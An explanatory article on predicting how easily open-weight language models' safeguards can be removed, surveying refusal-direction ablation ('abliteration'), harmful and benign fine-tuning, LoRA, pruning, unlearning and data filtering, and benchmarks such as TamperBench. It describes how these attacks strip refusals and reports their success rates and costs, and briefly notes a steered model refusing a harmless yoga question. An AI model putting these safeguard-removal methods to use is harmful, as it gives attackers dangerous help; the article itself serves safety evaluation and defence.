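# Predicting from a Model's Internals How Easily Its Safeguards Can Be Removed

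## Open-weight models and the ways their safeguards are removed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine what the model produces for a given input. Developers usually build safeguards into the weights before release, so that the model declines to help with a weapon or a fraud, or lacks the knowledge to do so. Researchers have shown repeatedly that modest changes to the weights weaken or remove these safeguards. The size of the change needed depends on the model and the safeguard, and recent research tries to predict it from measurements of the released model, before any tampering.

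### What a developer gives up at release

A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through a chat page or a programming interface. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that the developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who uses it for what. An open-weight model is a file that people can copy, and the developer can't update, restrict or withdraw their copies.

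*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between closed and open-weight models with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

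Closed services also filter the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can ship such filters with an open model, but the user can switch them off. Users can also avoid defences that monitor fine-tuning or repair a model afterwards, because these depend on a provider who controls the process, as Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAMPERBENCH*. The only safeguards sure to accompany the weights are those built into them at release.

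*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds that developers cannot observe what happens to a model after its release. It does identify one limit on misuse, which is that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. These requirements limit the removal of safeguards less than they limit running the model, because one actor can remove the safeguards and share the result.

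### Three kinds of safeguard

Trained refusal is the most familiar safeguard. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. Developers then train it further on example conversations, some of which show an assistant declining a harmful request. The model now refuses such requests, but it still has the knowledge it would need to comply.

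Unlearning is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. In a common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), developers push the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards a random vector while keeping its representation of other text close to the original. The model then does badly on the hazardous subject and roughly as well as before on everything else.

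Developers can filter a model's training data before pretraining, deleting documents that would teach it dangerous knowledge. Most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). In the most detailed public test, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch with and without documents bearing on biological threats. Their stronger filter removed between 8 and 10 per cent of all documents, with no visible loss of unrelated ability. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards tested alongside them. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which was not aimed at biology, also quickly eroded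 those safeguards but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

Filtering training data has two limitations. First, O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so a search tool can supply the knowledge that was filtered out. Second, filtering out toxic text has not made models durably less toxic or less willing to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but fails for general propensities, which a model can learn from almost any text. Developers who filter therefore still need refusal training for most kinds of harm.

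Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the pretraining data and also periodically updated the weights during pretraining to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and counted the fine-tuning tokens needed to bring a model of about one billion parameters to the medical performance of an unfiltered one. This took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU, and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression during pretraining. Even the last figure is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text. It is also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but resistance figures from separate studies can't be compared directly, and these two studies used different models, subjects and tests for recovery.

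### Fine-tuning, harmful and harmless

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a new and usually small set of examples. At each step, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the examples more probable. If the examples show an assistant complying with harmful requests, the model refuses less often. In the studies that Casper and colleagues review, dozens of steps were enough to undo the best ordinary safety training and unlearning. Developers of models hardened against fine-tuning often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best defences lasted several hundred when other teams attacked them.

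Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even harmless, commonly used datasets degrade a model's safety, though less than malicious ones do. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own paperwork may weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Three years later, Tse and colleagues still list this among the accident risks of open release, and Hossain and colleagues count it as tampering, along with malicious modification.

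Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces the computing resources that both kinds need. A weight matrix in a mid-sized model may have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. LoRA freezes the matrix and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two thin matrices, one with, say, eight columns and the other with eight rows. The correction then has about 65,000 adjustable numbers, 0.4 per cent of the original count, and needs correspondingly less memory. Its rank is eight, which means it can alter the matrix's output along at most eight independent directions, however long the training runs. Such a narrow change can remove refusal, which suggests that refusal depends on rather little of the network.

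Another method, which users of open models call abliteration, requires no examples of harmful answers. It edits the model so that it can no longer represent one particular direction in its activations. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that a pilot benchmark by the group Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails left on models edited this way.

### Activations, directions and projection

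A language model processes text in layers. Between layers, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In the models discussed below, this list has from about 1,500 to over 5,000 entries. Each layer reads the list and adds its own contribution, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A list of *n* numbers is also a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is an arrow of length one. Many concepts, such as a text's sentiment or language, seem to correspond to directions, with the concept more strongly present the further an activation extends along the arrow.

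Three numbers are enough for an example. Suppose that activations average (4, 5, 2) over a set of harmful prompts and (1, 1, 2) over a set of harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the direction *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Now a new prompt produces the activation *x* = (2, 6, 3). To find how far *x* reaches along *u*, multiply matching entries and add:

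*x* · *u* = 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 6.

The new prompt's component along *u* is 6, much closer to the harmful average's 6.4 than to the harmless average's 1.4, so the prompt looks harmful on this measure. The projection of *x* onto *u* is 6 times *u*, or (3.6, 4.8, 0). Subtracting it from *x* leaves (−1.6, 1.2, 3), which has no component along *u* and is otherwise unchanged. Removing a direction from a model means doing this subtraction throughout the network.

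The cosine compares directions without regard to length. Here *x* has length 7, so its cosine with *u* is 6/7, or about 0.86. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions.

A subspace is the set of all vectors made by combining a few directions. The directions *u* and *w* = (0, 0, 1) span a plane, and the projection of *x* onto that plane is (3.6, 4.8, 3). A subspace can contain most of a direction even when none of its axes matches that direction well. For example, (0, 0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of only 0.64 with *u* and 0.6 with *w*, but its projection onto the plane has length 0.88. *SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to diagnose fragile refusal, measures both the cosine and the projection length for this reason.

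### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (June 2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues applied this arithmetic to 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. Each layer and token position gives its own difference, so they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing little else.

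The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals and led the models to give unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests as well. For example, one Gemma model refused to describe the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Permanently editing the weights has the same effect as the subtraction. On 159 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench, the edit raised the attack success rate (the share of requests that the model answers instead of refusing) from 7 to 79 per cent for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the Llama 2 model of the same size, the rate rose from zero to 23 per cent with the developer's default system prompt, a standing instruction that includes safety guidelines, but to 80 per cent without it. The higher figure is the relevant one because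 anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the system prompt. Editing a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than five dollars in computing. Scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed in most models, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell consistently, by one to three and a half points in the largest model of each family.

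Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and left open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) later extracted separate directions for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, and for refusal, at the tokens that follow it. A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

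More than one direction can control refusal, contrary to the claim that there is only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimisation instead of averaging to search for refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They found cones of refusal directions, where a cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts. Every model tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone controlled refusal less well as dimensions were added, especially in smaller models.

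They also showed that directions at right angles need not be independent. Because the layers are nonlinear, removing one direction early in the network changed how strongly later layers expressed the other. They then required that removing either direction leave the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer, and still found several directions that met this stricter condition. In a small Gemma model, removing four of these together disabled refusal more effectively than removing the difference of averages.

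*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) widened the question to 11 kinds of refusal, including replies to incomplete requests and to requests beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any one of them had nearly the same effect, in that the models refused more of everything, but removing them had different effects. Without the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests.

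The most effective direction to remove also varies between models. Lee and colleagues removed several candidates in six models, and refusal fell clearly in four of them. The difference of averages worked best in some models, while a different direction worked best in Llama 3.1. They intervened at a single layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues intervened at all of them, which may partly explain the weaker effect. Removing a single direction is still a very effective way to switch off refusal, but a single direction is too simple an explanation of how refusal works. Many researchers now speak of a safety subspace of several dimensions, though whether one exists apart from a model's general abilities is disputed.

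### What a refusal test leaves open

An ordinary safety test sends harmful prompts to a model and counts the refusals. The 13 models studied in 2024 did well on such a test, but did poorly once a single direction was removed from their internal activations. Lee and colleagues stress that a model's refusals today do not show how stable its refusal will be after the next weight update. Two models with identical scores may also differ widely in how much tampering they withstand. An auditor can measure this by attacking a copy of the model, but each attack tests only one method and one budget, and the developer learns of a weakness only by creating a compromised copy.

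Measurements of an untouched model might give an earlier warning that its safeguards are easy to remove. The presence of a refusal direction can't provide that warning, since all 13 models had one. A forecast needs a quantity that differs between models and correlates with how much tampering their safeguards can withstand. The question is whether an auditor can find such a quantity in a model's weights and activations before anyone attacks it.

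## Measuring how much tampering a model withstands

Predictions of tamper resistance can only be checked if it is clearly defined. Here it means how much tampering a safeguard withstands, under a stated attack budget, while the model stays useful. Measuring it requires deciding which attacks to run, how large the attack budget is, what counts as harmful, how capable the attacked model must remain, and how to combine the results into one number.

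Researchers have not agreed on a standard way to measure how much tampering a model withstands. Casper and colleagues note that different teams measure the size of an attack in tokens, steps or computing power, which makes their results hard to compare. They also know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

### The choices behind a resistance score

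Most attack-based tests (trial attacks on a copy of the model) use fine-tuning. Pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging two models and quantisation (rounding the weights to save memory) can also weaken safeguards, but Casper and colleagues note that researchers have not yet tried them as deliberate attacks on models trained to resist tampering. A safeguard that withstands one type of attack may fail against another, so a resistance score means little without the name of the attack used to measure it.

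The attack budget is how many examples, training steps and tuning trials the attacker gets, and how much computing power. Tuning trials are attempts with different fine-tuning settings, such as how far each step moves the weights. An evaluator who tries only one combination of settings may mistake a poor choice for a strong safeguard. Published budgets are fairly small. According to *Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defence, leading studies typically allow up to 250 steps when the attack adjusts every weight, and 2,000 to 2,500 steps when it uses LoRA.

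The attack success rate is the simplest measure of harmfulness, but it counts vague and detailed answers equally. Many evaluators now use StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts with an automatic grader that scores each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and convincingness. The score depends partly on the grader: when Hossain and colleagues ran harmful attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average was 0.85 with one version of the StrongREJECT grader and 0.76 with another. Across their experiments, increases in StrongREJECT scores correlated only moderately (0.54 to 0.71) with increases on three other harmfulness tests. A forecast that works for one measure may therefore do worse on another.

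Evaluators also need to limit how much capability an attack may remove, because aggressive fine-tuning can produce a model that complies with every request but has little knowledge left. When Hossain and colleagues chose the most harmful attack on Qwen3-8B without regard to capability, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, fell from 59 to 18 per cent, not far above guessing. Multiple-choice tests can miss other damage. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning barely changed Llama models' multiple-choice accuracy but typically lowered the rated quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points.

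The last choice is how to summarise the results. The worst case across all attacks is the appropriate measure when an attacker can try everything and needs only one success. An average over attacks roughly indicates how much that attacker would have to search. A curve of harm against effort is the most informative, but it takes more work to produce and does not by itself rank models.

### TamperBench

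TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, reports both the worst case and the average. The team tested 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, each with up to eight billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had added defences to.

Each model faced nine attacks. Two imitated accidental damage by fine-tuning the model on harmless text, one adjusting every weight and the other using LoRA. Another two applied the same methods to harmful examples, and a fifth used harmful examples in French. Three more were forms of jailbreak-tuning, in which the harmful training examples also contain a jailbreak prompt. The ninth altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights. For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, an automated search ran 40 tuning trials of at most 1,024 steps each. The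 team discarded any trial that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10 per cent of its original value and kept the most harmful of the rest.

All 21 models failed, with worst-case StrongREJECT scores above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, but the choice among harmful fine-tuning attacks made little difference, since the weakest still averaged 0.76. The attack on internal representations was less effective against the larger models. It was also the only attack without a search over settings, because each run took seven to eight times the resources of fine-tuning.

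The team also ran a smaller test on two larger models, with 30 trials per attack and only 64 harmful examples. LoRA fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter models in the same families. The larger models showed no sign of being harder to tamper with.

Small models can look safer than they are. The smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 0.76 under harmful attacks, while the eight-billion-parameter one averaged 0.84. They refused about equally often (12 and 10 per cent), but the small model's answers were less specific and less convincing. A score computed from a model's weights could therefore correlate with these averages by tracking the model's general ability, even if it contained no information about its safeguards.

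Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant and usually includes refusal training, had opposite effects in two families. In Qwen3, the post-trained models were generally less harmful after the attacks than their base versions. The four-billion-parameter model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 under harmful attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version. This was partly because the post-trained model still refused more requests (15 against 9 per cent) and partly because its harmful answers were slightly lower in quality. In Llama 3, the post-trained models were more harmful than their base versions, clearly at one billion parameters but only slightly at three and eight billion. At eight billion, both versions refused 10 per cent of requests after the attacks, and the post-trained one gave marginally better answers. Training a model to follow instructions apparently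 also makes it better at following harmful ones once its refusals are gone. A forecast that treats post-training as a general sign of resistance would therefore be wrong for Llama 3.

The defended models did little better. The defence TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the defended model's MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, and none held against the full set of attacks while preserving capability. How resistant a model appeared depended heavily on the attack budget. Against a weakened attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful data, tuning the defence Booster on Qwen3-8B cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, harmfulness was still at least 0.82 for every version of the defences tuned this way.

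### The safety gap

StrongREJECT measures how persuasive a harmful answer is, which is different from how much the model knows about weapons. Dombrowski and colleagues try to capture both. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, usable help with harmful requests, and the safety gap as the difference in that capability before and after removal of the safeguards. A direct measurement would need a set of real weapons questions with expert answers, which would be dangerous to publish. They therefore multiply two substitutes:

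effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that are harmless in themselves and that models rarely refuse. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. For the largest Llama model, accuracy in biology was 0.85 throughout, and compliance rose from 0.03 to 0.80 after fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples. The gap is 0.85 × 0.80 − 0.85 × 0.03, or about 0.65. The same calculation for the other models, from the published biology results, gives:

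| Model | Accuracy before | Compliance before | Compliance after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.51 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
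| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The gap generally widens with model size, though not with every increase in size. As expected of trained refusal, removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, except in the smallest Qwen model. Larger models had more knowledge for the safeguards to suppress.

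A small gap can mean that a model had weak safeguards before anyone tampered with it. Llama 3.3 70B has a smaller gap than the 8B model because it already complied with 18 per cent of the dangerous requests as released, and the 1.5B Qwen model has almost no gap because it hardly refused to begin with. A model released without safeguards would have no gap at all. Of the two figures used to calculate the gap, capability after tampering is the more useful for judging danger. Dombrowski and colleagues caution that the product may be too high if models handle dangerous questions less well than the harmless ones in WMDP.

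The gap estimates what is at stake if the safeguards fail, not how hard it is to make them fail. None of the fine-tuning runs in the table lasted more than 24 steps, and the number of steps did not rise steadily with size.

### Endpoint against effort

Suppose two models go through the same 500-step attack. On scales from 0 to 1, both models' safety falls from 0.8 to 0.3, while their capability is 0.6 both before and after. The first model's safeguards collapse at step 40 and the second's at step 400. Testing only before and after the attack would give identical results for the two models, although the second took ten times as many steps to break.

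Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a measure that separates such models. At each checkpoint during the attack, they multiply safety by capability, so that a model can't earn a high score by becoming useless. They then add up the products over the whole attack:

tamper resistance integral = ∫ Safety(*t*) × Capability(*t*) d*t*, from step 0 to step *T*

Their published values lie between 0 and 1, which implies division by the length of the attack. In the example, the product is 0.48 before the collapse and 0.18 after it, so the two scores are:

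first model: (40 × 0.48 + 460 × 0.18) / 500 = 0.20

second model: (400 × 0.48 + 100 × 0.18) / 500 = 0.42

The integral distinguishes the models, but it reduces a tenfold difference in effort to a twofold difference in score. The score also depends on when the evaluator stops the attack. If the same attack ran for 5,000 steps, the scores would be 0.18 and 0.20, and the two models would look almost alike again, even though they would still collapse after 40 and 400 steps.

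Dahlgren and Muhamed attacked 11 models for 500 steps each, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. Scores ranged from 0.145 for Llama 3 8B with the TAR defence to 0.358 for Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, and did not appear to depend on model size. They multiply safety, measured as the error rate on WMDP biology questions, by capability, and the TAR model shows why. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. Guessing among four options would give an error rate of 0.75, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers.

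Small differences in the ranking mean little. The best of the three defended models led the undefended Llama 3.1 8B by 0.005, while changing the number of examples per step moved Llama's score by 0.022. A more basic problem is that an error rate on biology questions measures knowledge. This suits unlearning and data filtering, but refusing every dangerous request would not improve a model's score, and a model that never learned much biology would look resistant.

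Measuring a model repeatedly during fine-tuning gives a full curve instead of a single number. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six defences to four models with seven or eight billion parameters, then fine-tuned each on harmful examples for up to 3,375 steps, measuring harmfulness and capability at 21 checkpoints. Across three settings for the size of the updates, all 72 defended runs ended with a model more harmful than at release. The StrongREJECT harmfulness score rose by 0.37 on average. On Llama 3.1 with the largest updates, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended model's 0.528.

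One defence held on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.07, but that model's capability at release was 0.43, against 0.66 without the defence. In most other cases the defence delayed or disrupted the attack without preventing it, and an evaluator running a shorter test could have mistaken the delay for protection. Zloczower and colleagues recommend attacking an undefended copy in the same way, so that an evaluator can see how much of the effort is due to the defence. Their curves do not show the minimum effort needed, because each run followed a schedule designed for its full length, which began with very small updates.

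### Newer models compared with older ones

If developers were getting better at building safeguards into weights, the safeguards in newer models should be harder to remove than those in older ones. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on four pairs of older and newer models with 22 to 32 billion parameters. It measured residual refusal, the share of 972 harmful prompts that a model still refused after someone had edited out its refusal directions on a fixed budget. The table gives the change in residual refusal from the older to the newer model, in percentage points.

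| Older and newer model | Change in refusal as released | Change in refusal after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 |

The average change after editing is +12.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −13.9 to +39.5, so the four pairs do not establish a general trend. On a smaller pair of models, repeated runs with the same model and method often gave quite different results, with gaps of up to 25 points. Young estimated this run-to-run variation in two ways, and only the OLMo increase was clearly larger than both estimates.

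The other increases have simpler explanations. The newer Qwen model refused 13 points more than the older one before editing, which is enough to account for its lead afterwards. Gemma's increase came entirely from 200 prompts about malicious code that Young had compiled, and on the public prompt sets the newer Gemma refused 7 points less than the older one. The results were also different under another class of edit, with residual refusal 26 points lower in the newer Gemma and 34 points higher in the newer Qwen.

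The refusal rate left after a fixed-budget attack is also only an upper limit on what would remain after a better one. The most thoroughly edited Olmo-3.1 in Young's experiments still refused 10.8 per cent of the prompts, but a modified copy already in circulation refused only 0.7 per cent. For the newer Qwen, the figures were 14.0 and 1.4 per cent. Olmo-3.1 may well be harder to strip of its refusals than its predecessor, but a more effective edit still removed nearly all of them.

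### What is left to forecast

These results make the final state of an attacked model a poor target for prediction. All 21 models in TamperBench failed, so a prediction that every model would fail would have been right without any measurement. Predicting the exact worst-case score would add little, because comparable undefended models differ by only 0.04 and the choice of grader can shift results by more than that. The models may still differ in how much tampering it takes to make them fail.

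A usable outcome would be the smallest budget at which an attacked model passes a set level of harmfulness while keeping a set share of its capability, such as the number of steps needed to reach a StrongREJECT score of 0.5 with at most a 10 per cent loss on MMLU-Pro. If no attack reaches that point within a limit of, say, 1,000 steps, the evaluator should record the result as "more than 1,000 steps", not as "safe". The budget should include the search for a working attack. If an attacker needs 40 trials to find one that works in 50 steps, all 40 trials count towards the budget.

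Differences in cost also have to be large to deter attackers. Casper and colleagues warn that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they say it is unclear whether attackers would struggle to get the training data. At ten dollars per thousand steps, the two models in the worked example would cost 40 cents and four dollars to break. A score that ranked them correctly would predict a real difference, but one too small to deter any attacker.

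For trained refusal, making a safeguard harder to remove also stops helping beyond a certain point if the developer has published the base model, because an attacker can train that model to follow instructions instead. *Token Buncher* estimates that this takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or 270 to 1,400 times as much compute as its own fine-tuning attacks. A forecast of the compute needed to remove a safeguard could therefore matter in the range from under two GPU-hours to a few thousand. A geometric score computed from the untouched model would be useful if it could predict roughly where in that range a safeguard will fail.

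## Testing whether safety can be separated from capability

Separability is an obvious candidate for predicting how easily a model's safeguards can be removed. It is how far someone can change the model's safety-related directions without changing its capabilities, and the reverse. An auditor can measure some forms of it before anyone tampers with the model. It is less clear what a high value would mean for tamper resistance, because separability helps both attackers and careful users.

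### Two opposite predictions

If safety is well separated from capability in a model's weights, an attacker can easily remove it and keep a useful model. But a hospital that fine-tunes the model on its own paperwork can also avoid changing the safety-related directions, which leaves refusals intact. If safety and capability are entangled, the attacker has to give up capability to remove refusals, but the hospital's training unintentionally disturbs refusals.

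Two arrows of length one make the trade-off concrete. Let *s* stand for safety and *c* for some capability. Projecting *s* out of *c* removes a share of *c*'s squared length equal to the squared cosine between them:

| Cosine between *s* and *c* | Share of *c* removed | Share of *c* left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 19% |

An attacker who deletes *s* removes 1 per cent of the squared length of *c* in the top row and 81 per cent in the bottom row. To move the model along *c* but not *s*, a fine-tuner can subtract the shared part from each update, which leaves 99 per cent of the intended change, also in squared length, in the top row and 19 per cent in the bottom row. Without that subtraction, each unit of change along *c* also moves the model along *s* by 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 units, depending on the row. These figures are only illustrative, because real safeguards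 and capabilities involve many directions and squared length does not measure skill.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method meant to preserve a model's safeguards. It records the inputs that reach a layer when the model processes harmful prompts, finds the directions in which those inputs hardly vary, and confines weight changes to those directions. The layer's output on harmful prompts then stays almost the same. The method is useful only if the model can learn the new task within those directions, so it depends on whether safety and capability are separable.

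Researchers have used "separable" to describe three different findings. Prompts are separable if a simple classifier can distinguish harmful from harmless ones by the activations they produce. Weight updates are separable if safety training changes the weights in different directions from other training. Function is separable if removing some part of the model stops its refusals but leaves its other abilities intact. Tamper resistance depends on whether function is separable, so evidence about prompts or weight updates is relevant only to the extent that it predicts this.

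### Separable prompts and model width

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, argue that concepts become easier to separate as models grow wider, where width is the number of dimensions in each activation. They gave models of different widths short descriptions of pleasant and unpleasant events, then plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. At the third layer, the two sets were mixed in every model. At the last layer, they formed distinct clusters in models with more than 3,000 dimensions and overlapped in narrower ones. Linear probes, which are classifiers that draw a flat boundary through activation space, were clearly more accurate above about 2,000 dimensions.

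The theoretical argument uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of classifiers can fit labels assigned at random. For linear classifiers of bounded size *L*, trained on *N* examples in *D* dimensions, it grows no faster than

*L* × √(*D* / *N*).

Quadrupling the width doubles this limit. A wider model gives a classifier more freedom to find a separating direction, which an attacker can use to steer the model. But the formula is an upper limit on fitting any labels, including meaningless ones, so it doesn't show that wider models store safety further from capability. The experiment doesn't show this either, because it tested emotion instead of safety, as the smaller models had no safety-trained versions. The models also came from different families, and the wider ones were more capable in general.

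There is more direct evidence that attackers can exploit these directions. An attack that shifts activations along the refusal direction cut the Llama 2 7B chat model's refusals of harmful requests from 97 to 3 per cent. Teo and colleagues then added a bottleneck that compresses the activations into half as many dimensions, and trained the model on refusals and ordinary answers. Under the same attack, this model refused 95 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 55 per cent for a model trained the same way without the bottleneck. The bottleneck also worked on a Gemma model (82 per cent compared with zero) but made little difference to Qwen2 (23 per cent compared with 8).

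A second defence, which compresses part of the attention mechanism, kept refusals at 89 per cent or more in all three models, but left the model unable to answer many summarising, database and mathematics questions. These tests covered steering and not fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who retrains the model. Greater width may also bring redundancy. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that width is why their cones of refusal directions held up better in larger Qwen 2.5 models (activations have 5,120 entries in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B one).

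### Cutting safety out of the weights

The best-known evidence that safety can be separated from capability comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024). In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, they studied the Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and how much it mattered for answering ordinary ones, then deleted the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Deleting under 3 per cent of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90 per cent, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the original 7B model.

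That threshold is fairly generous. Three of the tests offer two options and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.38. A fall from 0.58 to 0.50 would erase over a third of the model's margin above guessing. A more precise edit removed parts of each weight matrix that mattered to refusals and were at right angles to the parts that mattered most to ordinary answers. This affected fewer than 100 of the 4,096 independent directions in a matrix. In one case, accuracy stayed at 0.58 while the model complied with 71 per cent of plain harmful requests, and with over 90 per cent when the attacker also manipulated the prompt or the sampling of answers.

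The edits worked only because Wei and colleagues first excluded the parts of the model that refusals share with ordinary answers. Without this step, deleting the weights most important to refusals lowered accuracy to about 0.35, and removing only the most important direction from each matrix lowered it to 0.38, both at the level of guessing. The parts of Llama 2 that contribute most to refusal therefore also support its general language ability, and only a smaller remainder can be removed with little loss of accuracy.

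Wei and colleagues also showed why separable prompts are a poor guide to that remainder. They trained a probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. More than half of the probes distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95 per cent accuracy. But deleting the heads with the best probes removed less safety, for the same loss of model accuracy, than deleting the selected weights. Many parts of a model contain information about whether a request is harmful, but most of them may not cause it to refuse.

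If safety were separable in the way that the careful fine-tuner needs, freezing the safety-critical weights should protect refusals. Wei and colleagues tried this while fine-tuning on examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset:

| Share of weights frozen | Attack success rate, 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
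| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped only against the smallest dataset. They suspect that fine-tuning builds new routes around the original safety mechanism.

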